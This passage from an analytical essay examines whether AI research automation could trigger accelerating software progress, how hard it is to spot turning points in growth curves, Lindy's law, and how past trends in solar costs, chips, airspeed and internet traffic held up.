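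Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the case for an explosion in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine AI systems that can do all AI research, and hold hardware fixed to see whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling then arrives sooner if it takes less than twice as much work as the last.

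In their toy model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. If each further doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and efficiency reaches infinity after eight months.

Outside the toy model, they measure the returns to research effort by r, the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research doubles. If AI does all the research and its output is proportional to software efficiency, then e = 1 − 1/r, so the threshold is r = 1. In the example above, r is about 1.5 when each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, and about 0.9 when each takes 10% longer. A fairly small difference in r therefore separates infinite growth within 20 months from a steady slowdown.

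Eth and Davidson take their estimates of the returns from Epoch AI. In image recognition the central estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other fields of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson raise the figure for AI research to between 1 and 4, because efficiency data omit some improvements, such as new abilities. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had increasing computing power for experiments and the AI researchers in their scenario would not. Both adjustments are guesses, and either one is large enough to move r across the threshold.

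In Forethought's scenario, progress can be fast even if r doesn't exceed 1. If software first doubles in a month and r is 0.7, it still improves about 30-fold in the first year before slowing down. Eth and Davidson consider this comparable to the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems, which comes partly from more hardware. The improvement would matter more in their scenario because the systems could already do all of AI research.

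### How far the model stretches, and what research can't replace

Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, object that such estimates apply their model far outside the conditions economists have observed. The economist Charles Jones designed the model for whole economies, in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year. In a software explosion, the research workforce would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The model also doesn't limit how much research can happen at the same time. With enough researchers, it predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

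The data are also weak. Researchers often measure research effort by counting published papers, but ideas cross between fields. For instance, language models rely on a technique that came largely from computer vision research, and a count of language papers leaves that research out. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for software progress, so they had to assume that progress was steady. Their estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

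They also estimated r from OpenAI's growth. The company's spending on compute was growing about 3.7-fold a year, its staff about 2.3-fold, and software efficiency about threefold. Compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending, and weighting the two inputs accordingly gives an r of about 0.96. But if compute stops growing and only the number of AI researchers rises, only the remaining third of the research input keeps increasing, which divides every estimate of r by three and puts them all below 1.

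Even this assumes that additional researchers can partly make up for a lack of compute. If each experiment needs a fixed amount of compute, a million more AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips, and no value of r would produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute in AI research. They found that the two are substitutes if small experiments are enough, but research needs both if experiments must be nearly as large as the biggest training runs.

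Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so fixed hardware can run more of them. They also point out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from runs that used less than a thousandth of its compute. But Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that most algorithmic progress so far has helped large training runs more than small ones. If new algorithms need large runs to produce gains, progress on fixed hardware would eventually stall even with unlimited ideas.

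Data may be just as hard to replace. Cunningham and colleagues list, as one argument against acceleration, that most algorithmic progress is really progress in training data. AI systems could help by filtering data and designing training exercises, but this is easier for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, than for work that only an expert can judge. Feedback could therefore speed up progress on checkable tasks but do little for much of the economy.

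Amdahl's law also applies to the feedback loop. If AI learns to improve only one stage of training, the other stages soon limit overall progress, so the acceleration is temporary.

### Nordhaus's tests for the whole economy

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asks whether information technology can replace other inputs across the economy. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers or producers switch to something as it becomes relatively cheaper. If the elasticity is above 1, whatever gets cheaper takes a growing share of spending, so computing would spread through the economy and growth would accelerate. If it is below 1, a growing share goes to whatever remains scarce, and further progress in computing adds little to growth.

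In a simulation, he assumes that information technology improves by 10% a year and has an elasticity of substitution with labour of 1.25. Economic growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. He defines the singularity as the point at which economic growth exceeds 20% a year. He then applies seven tests to American data, one on what consumers buy and six on production.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
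| --- | --- | --- |
| Consumers spend a growing share on goods whose prices fall fastest | The share of such goods fell slightly | Negative |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014 and drifted down | Negative |
| Capital takes a growing share of national income | Its share rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Positive, but about a century away |
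| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster relative to wages | The yearly fall slowed from 1.5% in the 1990s to 0.5% after 2000 | Negative |
| The capital stock grows much faster than output | It grew more slowly than output | Negative |
| Information capital takes over the capital stock | Software rose from almost nothing in 1960 to 1.6% in 2012 | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Wage growth speeds up | It fell from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% after 2000 | Negative |

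The negative results are good evidence that no economy-wide acceleration was under way when Nordhaus's data ended, between 2012 and 2014. The dates for the two positive results are much less reliable, because he got them by extending past trends at their existing pace, while the hypothesis he is testing implies that those trends would speed up. Economy-wide tests would also miss a feedback loop that was still confined to AI companies.

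Nordhaus published a journal version in 2021, before the boom in generative AI. Spending on data centres has since risen sharply, which has probably raised information capital's share of the capital stock. This spending may not have affected productivity yet. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

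### Measuring the loop inside AI companies

Cunningham and colleagues test the loop using Epoch AI's capability index, the ECI. They define the strength of each link in the loop as the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%, then multiply the strengths together. If the product is above 1, progress would accelerate even with no growth in human staff or compute, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

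In their calculation, algorithms have been getting about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also grown about threefold, so 1% more effort brings about 1% more efficiency. A 1% efficiency gain adds about 0.065 points to the ECI. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

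To estimate the actual figure, they use a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported working about four times as fast with Claude. The ECI had risen 16 points since February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was still doubtful. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. They conclude that feedback is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

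The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as they acknowledge. If the true speed-up was twofold, the return would be only about 4% per point. Other uncertainties make an acceleration look closer. The 9% return is an average over all 16 points. If the return had climbed steadily from zero, it would now be about 17%, which is above the threshold. One estimate they list puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7% if the other inputs stayed the same.

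Two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" in a research note for METR (2026) and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold, which depends on how strong the feedback is relative to how quickly further progress gets harder. AI research could cross this threshold before any acceleration was visible, and could also progress quickly without crossing it.

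The calculation leaves out money, although Cunningham and colleagues include it in their theory. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for compute, as in You and Bye's loop. If revenue triples in a year in which the ECI rises by 14 points, each point brings in about 8% more revenue. If compute grows in step with revenue, the money loop has a strength of about 0.51. The research loop, at 9% per point, has a strength of about 0.56. In their model the two strengths add up, and the sum is just above 1.

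This rough estimate relies on generous assumptions about both loops, namely that the fourfold speed-up is accurate and that better models caused all the growth in revenue. The ECI's steady rise since September 2024 also suggests that the true sum has been below 1, since a sum above 1 would have made progress accelerate. But the sum shows how a convergence argument could be right even if neither loop is strong enough by itself, because two loops that pass through the same models can cross the threshold together.

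## Why a turning point is hard to see before it has passed

Estimates of feedback are too rough to show whether AI progress will speed up or level off, so forecasters also check the growth curves for signs of a turn. On an S-curve, those signs are faint until close to the midpoint.

Far below the ceiling, the logistic formula K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))) is almost equal to

K · e^(−rm) · e^(rt)

which is an exponential. Early data therefore determine the growth rate r and the product K · e^(−rm), but they don't determine the ceiling K or the midpoint m separately. A higher ceiling with a later midpoint gives the same product. Making the ceiling ten times higher moves the midpoint back by log₂ 10, or 3.3, doubling times. For a quantity that doubles every four months, that is about 13 months.

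Suppose AI time horizons stand at 16 hours today and double every four months. The table compares this exponential trend with two logistic curves that have the same early growth but different ceilings. All values are in hours.

| Months from now | Exponential | Ceiling of 1,280 | Ceiling of 128 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −12 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| −4 | 8 | 7.95 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 16 | 15.8 | 14.2 |
| 4 | 32 | 31 | 26 |
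| 8 | 64 | 61 | 43 |
| 12 | 128 | 116 | 64 |
| 24 | 1,024 | 569 | 114 |

The lower curve reaches its midpoint in 12 months and the higher one in about 25. They are only 10% apart today, but in two years the higher curve will be five times the lower.

A logistic curve always falls below the exponential it initially follows by a percentage equal to the percentage of its ceiling it has reached. The shortfall is 11% three doubling times before the midpoint, 33% one doubling time before it, and 50% at the midpoint. The growth rate falls by the same percentages, so a doubling time that started at 4 months lengthens to 4.5, 6 and 8 months at those three points.

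Measurement error can easily hide the early shortfall from an exponential trend. METR estimates GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, with a 95% interval from about 1 hour to about 4.5 hours, roughly a factor of 2 in each direction. If errors of that size were independent, an analyst would need about 36 models, all three doublings before the midpoint, to distinguish an 11% shortfall from chance at the usual 95% level. One doubling before the midpoint, three models would be enough. These numbers assume that the analyst knows the exponential trend exactly, which makes the task look easier than it is. But models that take the same tests share some of their error, and that shared error matters less when comparing them with one another.

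### Fitting S-curves to simulated data

In *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (2025), the mathematician John D. Cook tested how well a standard program can recover a known ceiling. He generated 16 random points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and added errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The program failed to find a best fit when the points came only from the early part of the curve, or even from everything up to the midpoint. Its estimates of the ceiling ranged from 0.83 to 1.70 with points up to 88% of the ceiling, and from 0.90 to 1.18 with points up to 95%.

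More data from the same stretch of the curve barely help. One of Cook's readers repeated the exercise with 10,000 points from the early part. The estimated growth rate was between 0.91 and 1.01 (the true value was 1), but the ceiling and midpoint remained uncertain because a change in one could still offset a change in the other.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) cites a similar demonstration from 2020, in which Constance Crozier refitted an S-curve as each new noisy point arrived. The best fit was still wrong after more than 40 points, when the data had reached the nearly straight middle of the curve. It became right only when the data started to level off.

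These errors tend to go in one direction. Sandberg and colleagues find that fits to early data usually put the midpoint close to the present, and therefore the ceiling at about twice the current value. In their simulated epidemic, the estimated midpoint kept moving later with the forecast date until the real midpoint, around day 20. Selection is probably part of the reason, since there is an S-curve to publish only if the latest points happen to fall below the trend, which makes the best-fitting curve bend soon. If they happen to fall above it, the best-fitting ceiling is infinite.

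Sandberg and colleagues find the same bias in real forecasts. For decades, analysts predicted that world oil production was about to peak, but it kept rising. A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 predicted a total of 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, and by the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote, the actual number was at least ten times as high. They collected these cases as warnings, not as a representative sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often such forecasts fail.

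They also tested whether it helps to know the growth rate in advance. They ran 500 simulations, each with five noisy points from before the midpoint of a curve whose ceiling was 1. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when they treated the growth rate as unknown and 1.04 when they treated it as known. The second average is weak evidence that knowing the growth rate helps, because they had assumed that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The average of that range is 1, so someone who ignored the data would have guessed right.

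### When even perfect data are not enough

Three exact measurements determine all three parameters of a logistic curve, so perfect data would solve the problem for someone who knew that the curve was logistic. But growth can slow down in other ways. Sandberg and colleagues write the growth rate as r · H(x), where H is a damping factor that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. For a logistic curve, H = 1 − x/K, and the damping begins immediately. If instead

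H(x) = min(1, 2 − 2x/K)

there is no damping until the curve reaches half its ceiling, which is also its inflection point. Up to that moment the curve is exactly exponential, so no amount of error-free early data could reveal where the inflection point is. AI growth might work roughly like this if, for example, the electricity supply had no effect on the construction of data centres until spare capacity ran out.

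The later part of a curve can also depend on people whom the early data don't cover. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics in which a tenth of the population differed from the rest. In one, 80% of the larger group was immune. In the other, nobody in that group was immune, but its members took ten days to become infectious. Case numbers were the same in both epidemics for 18 days and then diverged sharply. Sales of a new product are hard to forecast for the same reason if the first buyers aren't like everyone else.

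### A slowdown that isn't a peak

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model to Spain's COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks into the national lockdown. The curve was already bending, but the model gave a 26% chance that the lockdown would make cases peak and a 74% chance that it would only slow their growth. Cases peaked around 18 April, but Spain had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, so the peak doesn't prove the forecast wrong.

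In their model, a lockdown first slows the growth in cases. Cases then either start to fall or return to exponential growth at a lower rate, and the early slowdown looks much the same either way. With the middle values of their fitted parameters, cases double every 1.7 days before the lockdown and eventually every 31 days after it, so they never peak.

Castro and colleagues then used those values to generate data with no measurement error and fitted the model again. Data from the growing phase still fit widely different futures, with a 3% chance that the lockdown would stop the epidemic, so better data alone would not have made the forecast precise.

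A slowdown in an AI growth curve could be either the approach to a ceiling or a downward trend break followed by slower exponential growth, like the break in chip sales since 2024.

Analysts can sometimes recognise a turning point soon after it has passed. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* finds that three turning points in Toronto's 2003 SARS outbreak were detectable 5 to 10 days after they happened. One was the start of a second wave, which no single S-curve fitted to the first wave could have predicted. The turning points were about a month apart, so even this delay was a sizeable part of each phase. AI developers release models much less often than health authorities count cases, so the equivalent delay for AI would probably be months.

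Knowledge from outside the curve can improve estimates. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* reports that in the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016, estimates of the final number of cases stabilized only with data from slightly after the turning point. But researchers knew that mosquitoes become scarce in May, so the turning point would probably come before then. When they fixed the turning point at a plausible date, the estimates improved.

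One rule of thumb is that forecasts are reliable once the curve has passed a third of its ceiling, but the rule is useless unless the ceiling is known independently of the fit. When the ceiling is unknown, Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating the fitted value as a lower bound, or as an upper bound if there is reason to think that growth meets strong resistance early on. The forecaster Modis recommends fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeping the highest ceiling.

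### Seeing an acceleration too soon

Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and announce an upward trend break that isn't there. They do this most easily by picking the date where a chart seems to kink and testing it as if it had been the only candidate. At the usual 5% level, a test of one date finds a false break in 5% of steady trends. Ten independent tests would find at least one false break in 40% of them (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Tests of neighbouring dates overlap, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

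Analysts can allow for the search by requiring stronger evidence. In a standard test for a change in one coefficient, the test statistic has to exceed about 3.8 if the analyst fixed the date in advance. Donald Andrews calculated in 1993 that it has to reach nearly 9 if the analyst searched the middle 70% of the data for the best date. The Bayesian information criterion sets a similar threshold if the break date counts as a parameter. For each added parameter, twice the log-likelihood (a measure of how well the model fits) has to rise by the natural logarithm of the number of data points. With 50 points, that comes to 7.8 for a new slope and a new date together.

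Growth rates estimated over short windows are very uncertain. Suppose the true doubling time is four months, one model comes out each month, and each measurement has a 95% error of a factor of 2. With 24 months of data, the 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 3.6 to 4.5 months. With 12 months of data, it runs from 3 to 6 months. With six months of data, it runs from 2 to 90 months, so the same steady trend could look like a sharp acceleration or a near stop.

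Charts that show only record-setting models add an upward bias, because a model is more likely to set a record if measurement error raises its score. This bias grows with the number of models tested. With the same factor-of-2 errors, the best score among ten equally capable models is on average about 40% higher than the best of two. If developers went from releasing two leading models at a time to releasing ten, the record would rise by half a doubling without any model being more capable, which would look like two months of extra progress. A chart of records also can't go down, so a slowdown shows up only as a gap after the last point, which is easy to overlook.

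A test for a trend break has to account for these choices. The analyst can simulate many data sets with a constant growth rate and realistic errors, then select records and search for a break in each, just as with the real data. If breaks as large as the observed one are common in the simulations, the observed one is weak evidence that the growth rate changed. The search should exclude dates near either end of the data, where a few unusual points can produce a break. The analyst should also test gradual acceleration as an alternative to a sharp break.

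New data are the best check on a proposed turning point, because nobody could have used them to choose its date. Forecasters can now test an acceleration dated to the spring of 2024 against more than two years of later models, but they have almost no later data for testing a break dated to the summer of 2026.

### Lindy's law

A forecaster who cannot tell from the curve or its causes when a trend will end still needs a starting assumption. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), the essayist Scott Alexander recommends Lindy's law, which holds that a process will on average continue for about as long as it has lasted so far. He dates the current era of AI progress to 2019 and gives a seven-year-old trend a 22% chance of ending within another two years.

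Alexander agrees with AI sceptics that every exponential eventually flattens, but sees no reason why the bend should come just when someone is analysing the data. His examples include UN demographers who kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, energy forecasters who kept predicting the same for solar power's growth, and a Wharton team that fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons shortly before a new model far exceeded it. He chose these cases because the forecasts failed, so they aren't evidence of how often a predicted bend comes when forecast.

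The 22% comes from a Pareto distribution, in which something that has lasted t₀ has a t₀/t chance of reaching age t. A seven-year-old trend therefore has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of reaching nine years and a 50% chance of reaching 14. Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* that this formula holds if the law is about the median remaining lifetime. If the law is about the mean, the probability is (t₀/t)², and the chance of the trend ending within two years rises from 22% to 40%. The two versions can't both be true of the same thing. Alexander states the law in terms of the average but calculates with the median version.

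The law can hold even if the trend's risk of ending never falls. Suppose this risk is constant but unknown, and at first every value from zero to some maximum seems equally likely. The longer the trend lasts, the less plausible the high values become. Ord shows that the estimated chance of survival then approaches a curve proportional to 1/t, which gives the 22%. Laplace's law of succession, published in 1814, applies the same reasoning to separate trials. After seven years without a break, it gives a 20% chance of a break in the next two years.

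The result changes if the risk of the trend ending rises with the trend's age. If the risk rises in proportion to age, Ord's formula gives a 40% chance of the trend ending within two years. If it rises with the square of age, the chance is 53%. If it rises exponentially, as the risk of death does in old people, Lindy's law fails completely. The growth of AI has relied on exponentially rising spending, so it's plausible that the risk is rising quickly too.

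### Objections to the law, and replies

The most important objection is that forecasters often know something about what will end a trend. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) criticises the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's version of the same formula. In 1969 Gott visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old, and assumed there was nothing special about the timing of his visit. He calculated a 50% chance that the wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell after 20.

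Caves points out that the same rule gives a 50-year-old woman a one-in-three chance of living past 150. Similarly, when a 30-minute timer has been running for 20 minutes, the rule gives a two-in-three chance that at least ten minutes are left, even though exactly ten are left. The rule suits only someone who has no idea how long such things usually last.

Alexander largely accepts this. He recommends Lindy's law only for cases of real ignorance and says understanding the process is better. But forecasters aren't completely ignorant about AI. By August 2026, for instance, revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic had been tripling yearly for about 2.6 years. Under Lindy's law, that growth has a 30% chance of lasting another six years, which is how long their revenue would need to match the present world economy. Anyone who thinks this is much less likely than 30% is using knowledge that the law doesn't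 include.

The law's estimate also depends heavily on the starting date. Epoch AI measures the growth of training compute from 2010, and a trend of that age would have had only an 11% chance of ending within two years when Alexander wrote. For the faster capability growth that Epoch dates to April 2024, the chance would have been 49%. These estimates can both be reasonable because they apply to different trends. The current pace of progress could easily end while the longer trend continues at its older, slower rate. A forecaster therefore has to specify which trend is supposed to continue before using the law.

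Other critics point to the stock market. If Lindy's law applied to share prices, investors could beat the market by buying the shares that had risen most over the past three years and holding them for another three, but this doesn't work. Defenders reply that recent winners do tend to keep outperforming for a while before the effect reverses. Share prices are also an unusually hard case for the law, because investors who spot a predictable rise buy at once, which removes it. Trading can't remove a trend in AI capability in this way. Still, the example shows that the law isn't universal.

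Another complaint is that the law always places the present at the midpoint of a process, even on the last day of that process. This is less serious because a median forecast should be too long about half the time, and any forecast that gives an event less than a 100% chance of happening today will look wrong on some days when it happens.

Alexander argues that anyone who claims AI will never reach some dangerous level of capability should either present a model of what will stop it or explain why they don't accept Lindy's law as the default. But the law also gives a 50% chance that the trend will speed up or slow down within seven years, so people who expect it to continue for decades need a model too. According to Ord, experiments have confirmed the Lindy effect for some categories but not others, so whether it is a good default for technology depends on how long earlier technological trends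 lasted.

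## How extrapolation has fared in other technologies

Researchers can test how well earlier technological trends held up by hindcasting, which means giving a forecasting method only the data up to some past year and scoring its forecasts against what followed. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) hindcast the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and aluminium. They had 10 to 39 years of data on each technology's production and inflation-adjusted cost.

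Nagy and his team compared six formulas. One was the general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, and in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. They fitted each formula to the data before a given year, forecast the cost in every later year, and repeated this for other starting years. They measured error as the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs, so a forecast of twice the true cost counts the same as a forecast of half.

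Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The square root of the error grew by about 0.025 for each year a forecast looked ahead, so the error itself grew at an increasing rate. From data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. The typical error was a factor of 2 for 2020 (3 to 12 cents) and a factor of about 5 for 2030 (0.4 to 11 cents). A more complicated formula that combined the two laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it.

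The two laws nearly tied because production of almost all 62 technologies grew roughly exponentially. If cost falls as e^(−at) and cumulative production grows as e^(gt), then cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −a/g, which is Wright's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that the two laws' errors usually have the same sign and a similar size. Agreement between them therefore adds little evidence beyond what either law provides alone. The laws would disagree if production growth slowed, because only Wright's law implies that cost reductions would slow too.

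### An error band for a single forecast

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far to trust a forecast for one technology. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant trend plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate, so one bad year raises costs in all later years. The forecaster starts from the latest cost and extends the average past change. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, m is the number of past yearly changes and τ is the number of years ahead, the variance of the forecast error is

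K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from error in estimating the trend. For a forecast ten years ahead, their sum is 30 with five years of past changes and 13 with 33 years.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies with 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on only five yearly changes. Errors grew with the length of the forecast as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. To account for this, they let part of each shock carry over into the next year. They chose a carry-over parameter of 0.63 to fit the observed errors, although direct estimates averaged about 0.25, so the final error bands aren't a fully independent prediction. Forecasts of up to 11 years showed no significant bias, but over longer periods progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

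Their figures for solar panels provide an example. In 2013 panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity, the logarithm of cost had been falling by 0.10 a year, and K was 0.15. Extending the trend ten years gives a cost of 0.82 × e^(−1), or $0.30. The basic formula gives a standard deviation of 0.15 × √13, or 0.54, and the carry-over raises it to 0.73. The 95% band therefore extends a factor of about 4.2 in each direction, from $0.07 to $1.26.

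Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) put the 2023 cost at $260 per kilowatt in 2020 dollars, or about $0.23 per watt in 2013 dollars, in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* The forecast was about 30% too high. That is good for a ten-year forecast, but the band ran from a 91% fall to a 50% rise, so it included almost any plausible outcome. The thousands of pooled forecasts are much better evidence that the bands are about the right width.

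*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) applied similar error bands to Wright's law. In hindcasts for solar, wind and batteries, most later costs were within the 95% bands. However, these hindcasts used actual later production as an input, which a real forecaster would also have had to predict.

By splitting costs into parts, Baumgärtner and Farmer show how a steady trend can end for a foreseeable reason. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, haven't fallen in almost three decades of data. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total. If both trends continue, the cost of wind power will approach a minimum of about $35 per megawatt-hour, which extrapolating only the total would miss. For solar, both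 equipment and other costs have fallen by about 12% a year, so Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the exponential decline to continue.

### Solar power and the projections that levelled off

Among the forecasters who kept expecting solar power's growth to level off was the International Energy Agency (IEA). *Beyond 2050* (2025) finds that its earlier scenarios consistently underestimated solar capacity. Cost projections had the same problem. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections from nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none was as high as 6%. The actual figure was 15%. Over the decade, that is the difference between costs falling by 23% and by 80%. (With only nine teams, the projections are far from 2,905 independent opinions.)

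One likely reason the models underestimated solar growth is that modellers put limits into them by hand. They set minimum costs for solar, which actual costs repeatedly fell below, and capped how fast the world could install panels. Without such limits the models would have projected implausibly fast growth, but every limit lowered the growth they projected.

Extrapolating solar's past growth, by contrast, overestimated its share of energy use. In an appendix, Farmer and Lafond noted that solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year for three decades, while total energy use grew by 2.6%. Solar supplied 0.22% of the world's energy in 2013, and if both trends continued it would supply 20% by 2027. Those trends imply a share of about 6% in 2023, but the actual share was about 2.5%, even though solar output had grown roughly twelvefold in ten years, or 28% a year. In the IEA's optimistic scenario at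 the time, solar would supply 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. Solar already supplied about 7% by 2024.

In *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* (2026), Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues attribute the poor performance of fitted S-curves in forecasting solar and wind power partly to new policies, which often set off another burst of growth after what looked like the final slowdown. Their own model combines the growth patterns of many countries. Given data up to 2015, it forecast that solar would supply 4.8% of the world's electricity in 2023, with a 50% range of 3.6% to 6.3%. The actual share was about 5.5%. For onshore wind it forecast 7.8%, with a range of 7.1% to 8.8%, and the actual share of 7% fell just below that range.

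A forecaster in 2010 could have known that solar costs would probably keep falling quickly. Way and colleagues cite a forecast from that year, based on Wright's law, that came much closer to the 2020 cost than any official projection. Deployment was harder to predict because it also depended on subsidies and on how fast China would build factories. But the price history gave no reason to expect the levelling off that the IEA kept projecting.

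The trend may now be changing, but the evidence is weak. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* reports that the cost of solar electricity rose by 1% in 2025, although plants became 6% cheaper to build. One flat year is less than one standard deviation from the trend, by Farmer and Lafond's estimate of the yearly noise in panel prices.

### Moore's law and the end of faster clocks

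Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year. In 1975 he revised this to every two years. Chipmakers kept close to that pace by replacing one technology after another. They switched from aluminium to copper wiring in the late 1990s, used new insulating materials in transistors from 2007, and replaced flat transistors with ones built on upright fins a few years later. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a test in which researchers fitted Moore's law to processors from 1970 to 2014. All the transistor counts for the next four years fell within their forecast band.

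Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs per second, had been growing at a similar pace. It rose from about 0.033 GHz (billion cycles per second) in 1990 to 1 GHz in 2000 and 3.8 GHz in late 2004, when Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz version of its Pentium 4. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors reached about 6 GHz. If clock speed had kept doubling every two years, it would have reached almost 4,000 GHz. Transistor counts kept growing during those years, from 125 million on a 2004 Pentium 4 to 208 billion on Nvidia's 2024 Blackwell processor. They doubled about every 1.9 years by this comparison, although Blackwell is a different kind of processor and joins two pieces of silicon.

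The trends separated because of heat. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to C · V² · f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that when every dimension of a transistor shrinks to 0.7 of its former size, capacitance and voltage also fall to 0.7 of their former values and the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor then uses about half as much power, and twice as many fit into the same area, so the heat per area stays the same.

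By the mid-2000s engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. With the voltage fixed, a smaller, faster transistor uses as much power as before (0.7 × 1.4 is about 1), so putting twice as many in the same area doubles the heat. Designers stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. Work that many processors could share kept getting faster, while programs that had to run step by step gained much less.

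In February 2001 Intel's Patrick Gelsinger warned that, if trends continued, chips would give off as much heat per area as a nuclear reactor by about 2005. Yet the industry's official roadmap that year projected that clock speeds would pass 11 GHz in 2010. Nothing in the clock-speed data suggested that the trend would break. Someone who also plotted heat per area could have predicted that one of the two trends would have to break within several years, though it would have been harder to tell which one.

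### Airspeed records

Aircraft speed records are the clearest case of growth that came from successive S-curves and then stopped. A propeller plane with a piston engine reached 755 km/h in 1939. A jet reached 975 km/h in 1945, and by 1965 the record was about 3,330 km/h, which means it had doubled about every 12 years since 1939. In 1976 an American SR-71 spy plane, whose engines worked partly as ramjets at high speed, reached 3,530 km/h, only 6% faster than the 1965 record. The SR-71's record still stands.

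In 1965 a forecaster could have worked out that the trend in aircraft speed had to end eventually, because three more doublings would have brought speeds to about 27,000 km/h by 2001, almost fast enough to orbit the Earth. That limit was 36 years away, but the trend stopped almost at once. Heat was a more immediate problem, because air heats an aircraft roughly in proportion to the square of its speed. Doubling the SR-71's speed would have meant about four times the heating.

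Faster flight was possible despite the heat. In 1967 the X-15, a rocket plane launched from under a bomber, flew at more than 7,200 km/h, though it didn't qualify for the speed record. But nobody was willing to pay for faster aircraft. Missiles and satellites had taken over much of the work of the fastest military planes, and in 1971 the US Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests that a smart engineer could have worked out the limit of ramjets, and a smart economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next technology. The engineer's prediction is plausible, but the economist's is easier to make in hindsight, since airlines in the 1960s had reserved more than 100 of the planned American supersonic airliners. Demand for more speed looked strong until buyers had to weigh it against fuel costs and noise.

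### The telecom boom

In the late 1990s many telecom companies and investors believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The US Department of Commerce repeated the claim in a report in April 1998. Later that year Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, published estimates showing that traffic was doubling about once a year. The table shows Odlyzko's later estimates for the main American networks, and what traffic would have been if it had doubled every 100 days after 1996.

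| December of | Estimated traffic, terabytes a month | If doubling every 100 days after 1996 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1994 | 16 | |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
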